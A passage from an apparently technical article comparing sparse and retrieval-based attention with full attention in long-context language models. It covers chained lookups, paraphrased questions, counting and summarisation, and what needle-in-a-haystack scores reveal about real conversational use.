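The evidence mostly fits this account. After further training on 256K-token texts, Hu and colleagues' 345-million-parameter HiLS model solved 56% of variable-tracking tasks at that length, while a full-attention model with the same training solved 5%, but the variable chains had at most two links. Oskin's method lost 20 points on variable tracking with Llama and 11 with Mistral. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) compared training-free methods across three model families on texts of up to 64K tokens. Among methods that speed up prefill, the one that picks separate chunks for each block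 of queries did best on variable tracking and other tasks that need several steps or a broad view of the text. No method was best on every task.

A model can fail a chained question even when the search succeeds. In Oskin's two-lookup questions, the sentence with the linking name was inside the recent window. At 32K tokens, Mistral wrote that name in 95 of 100 answers under full attention, 73 with the far window, and 75 with the recent window alone. Much of its deficit on these questions therefore involved text that it could read directly.

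### When the question shares no word with the passage

A search by rare words cannot match a question about a "truck entrance" to a passage about a "lorry gate". In Oskin's measurements, full attention also mostly fails to make this match when the passage is far away, even though it covers every token and compares learned vectors instead of spellings.

Each document contained a seven-digit code for a named item and three codes in the same format for other items. The question either named the item or described it without using any content word from the passage. All models had full attention over the document.

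| Question and position of the passage | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, about 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, far back | 7–11% | 9–16% | 0% |
| Name, far back | 89% | 94% | 94% |

"Far back" means 32K tokens for Mistral and 128K for the Llama models, and the ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example. Greater size helped at middle distances. At 20,000 tokens, the 70B model answered 75% of the described questions and the 8B model 17%, but at 128K the 70B model answered none of 82. Oskin compares the result with NoLiMa, an earlier benchmark that recorded a similar collapse using needles that share no words with their questions. Results from three models in two families may not hold for all models, but they show that full attention also fails this way, so a retrieval method with the same failure did not introduce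 it.

Better search inside attention would not be enough to restore recall by description. On Llama 3.1 8B, Oskin ranked distant sentences by a vector for their content. This put the described sentence into the far window in all 27 trials, but the model never read the code from it. With the right sentence moved to just beyond the recent window, Mistral answered correctly 24 times out of 25 when the question used the name and once out of 25 when it used a description.

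Asking the model to name the described thing first worked much better. Under full attention, this raised correct answers from 9 to 56 out of 81 with Mistral and from 13 to 61 with the 8B Llama. The name also gives the far window a rare word to search for, and with that window the two models got 36 and about 50 right. Pasting the passage into the prompt might also work, because all three models understood descriptions at short distances. A text encoder trained on meaning, like the one in MATCH, could find the passage.

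Paraphrase may also explain part of Llama's 19-point loss on RULER's first question-answering task, where the questions use ordinary language. Oskin attributes that loss to chains instead.

### Counts and summaries

A search that returns the best matches is poorly suited to counting, but a small random sample can still answer some questions about a whole text. Suppose the log has 300 repairs and 30 inspections, spread evenly. A random 64 of the 2,048 chunks would contain about nine repairs and one inspection, so the model would almost always identify repairs as more common. With 200 inspections, the sample would contain about nine repairs and six inspections, and it would show more repairs only about three times in four. Neither sample would give an exact count. Retrieval, however, doesn't sample at random. If the search favours repairs, the fetched chunks will contain many repairs, whatever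 the true proportion.

This explains the odd result for the most frequent words in the RULER table. At 128K tokens, Llama did slightly better with the recent window alone than with full attention, presumably because the last 8,000 tokens were enough to show which words were most frequent. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for deliberate sampling. Its method computes the attention weights and then reads the values of only a random sample of tokens. An 8B Llama model scored 97.9% on frequent words with 256 of 8,192 tokens, the same 3% as in the harbour example, and 96.3% with 64 tokens.

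When asked to find the ten most common words in a 128K text, Llama scored about 1% even with full attention, so retrieval could hardly lower its score. At 32K, Mistral scored 27% with full attention and 4% with the far window, so leaving text out did lower its score.

Full attention also has difficulty counting, because its weights always add up to one. A head that attends equally to 300 repair entries outputs their average, which may look the same as the average of 30. An attention sink can reveal the number indirectly. If the sink has as much weight as 100 entries, it gets 25% of the total when there are 300 repairs and 24.9% when there are 301, a difference too small for an exact count.

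A search for the best keys can miss information when an output depends on many small contributions. Zharkov and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that even a perfect search over the ordinary keys must fetch a number of keys proportional to √N/ε in the worst case. Here N is the context length in tokens, and the error may be at most ε times the length of the longest value vector. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 3,600 keys for ε = 0.1 at 131,072 tokens and about 36,000 for ε = 0.01. Their proof constructs a text in which the answer depends on a slight majority among many tokens with little attention weight, while decoys with more weight fill the top of the search results.

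The loss also appears in practice. On a set of RULER examples at 128K tokens, keeping only the 128 best keys from an exact search scored 40.6%, 21 points below full attention. Softmax Lift also uses 128 keys but weights them to represent the rest, and it scored only about one point below full attention. Much of the loss therefore came from ignoring the keys that were left out.

*Recursive Sparse Attention* avoids this by keeping a rough summary of everything it doesn't fetch. It groups every 16 tokens, then every 16 of those groups, and so on, and gives each group one key and the average of its values. Groups that the search skips still enter the softmax through these averages. At a million tokens, each token reads entries equal to 1.16% of the text, and the model scores 60.5 on RULER, compared with 40.0 for the best alternative tested. That score is an average over all the RULER tasks, so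 we can't tell from it how much the summaries help with counting.

Ordinary summarisation seems to degrade less than counting, probably because documents repeat their main points. On LongBench texts longer than 8K tokens, the 7B HiLS model scored 18.1 on summarisation, and full attention extended with YaRN scored 18.0. They scored 5.3 and 2.5 on the synthetic tasks, which include counting passages, so neither could do them. LongBench grades summaries by their overlap with a reference text, so a summary that leaves out an important exception may lose few points.

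### What a needle score can tell a user

A model that can't find a single distinctive sentence at a given length is unlikely to manage anything harder at that length. A good score shows that information can reach the answer from that distance and that the search works when the question repeats a rare word from the passage. It is weak evidence about other tasks, even closely related ones. In their 256K training experiment, Hu and colleagues first enlarged the RoPE base, a common way to prepare a model for longer texts. The HiLS model then scored 100% at finding a single needle in 256K tokens, but only 5% at returning two of six. Full attention scored 99% and 6%. Without the enlarged base, HiLS scored 98% and 79%, so the two HiLS models differed greatly on the harder test despite nearly equal single-needle scores.

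Real requests also differ from needle questions. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ten people's conversations with an AI companion, with 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. Across all the conversations, the researchers identified 404 such messages and recorded which earlier messages a good reply to each would need. They then checked how often a context of a given size would contain all the earlier messages needed for a reply.

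| Most recent tokens available | Messages with everything they need |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 10.9% |
| 32,000 | 24.8% |
| 128,000 | 45.3% |
| 200,000 | 56.7% |
| 400,000 | 78.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

This calculation did not use a model, so the figures show what text would be available, not whether a model would use it. If a model had only the last 128,000 tokens, more than half of these messages would lack some of the text they need, even with perfect recall. The percentages depend on how long the conversations are. Two of the ten people account for 336 of the 404 messages, and the longest history has about 842,000 tokens.

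Keyword search is a weak substitute for a longer context here. Its top five results included a needed message in 24.8% of the 404 cases, compared with 2.2% for the five most recent messages. But across all user messages that needed any earlier text, the five most recent messages included a needed one 95.9% of the time, so an overall average would hide how rarely they do when the needed text is distant.

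Behnam and colleagues also compared these real messages with questions written for testing. The strength of the best keyword match separated answerable from unanswerable test questions in 70% of pairs (chance is 50%), but it separated real messages that needed older text from those that did not in only 55%. They conclude that a test question shares more words with its evidence than a message in conversation does. Needle questions usually repeat the needle's keyword exactly, so results on them are likely to overstate how well a search will work in use.

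Retrieval can also make replies worse when the request doesn't need it. Replacing the ten most recent messages with the ten best keyword matches lowered the average quality of replies from 1.59 to 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 2. But it raised quality from 1.51 to 1.70 on the 250 messages that referred to something no longer on the screen. Models that combine a window with retrieval avoid this trade-off because they keep the recent text.

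A better test for someone choosing a model would use their own documents and questions from people who have not just read the answers. It would report results separately for each kind of question, at several distances. It would also include a run with full attention where the text fits, since only that comparison shows which failures come from retrieval.
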